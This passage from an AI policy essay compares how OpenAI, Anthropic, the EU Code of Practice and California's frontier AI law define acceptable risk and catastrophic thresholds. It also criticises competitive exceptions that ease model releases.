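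All three policies focus mainly on what a model could do or enable someone to do, and whether the safeguards are adequate. They do not take into account how often the model gives everyone else a good answer. Rates can still be useful evidence if they cover the dangerous area itself. For example, whether a filter is good enough depends partly on the share of attempts to get help with a biological weapon that it blocks, but not on the share of all ChatGPT answers that are harmless.

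Both the suicides in the lawsuits and the break-in fall far below OpenAI's threshold. The company says its other safeguards cover smaller harms. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to many deaths in separate incidents would fall outside that definition, which leaves such cases mostly to consumer protection law and private lawsuits.

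The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has the clearest rule on accepting risk. Commitment 4 of its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers that sign to specify criteria for acceptable systemic risk, and to use them to decide whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains that developers must set measurable risk tiers in advance, based on capabilities, and should release a model only when all of its systemic risks are acceptable. A low risk in one area therefore cannot make up for an unacceptable one in another. But each developer chooses its own level of acceptable risk, so a lenient one could set it high from the start.

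None of these policies allows a good average to offset a known severe failure, but some make allowances for competition. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, Anthropic's rewritten policy dropped its promise to hold back on its own whenever its safeguards were not ready.

This argument resembles the claim that stopping a robotaxi fleet would only return people to more dangerous cars. If a dangerous model is already available, releasing a second may add little risk. But the second model gives attackers another set of safeguards to try to get past, and if every company reasons this way, each release makes the next easier to justify.
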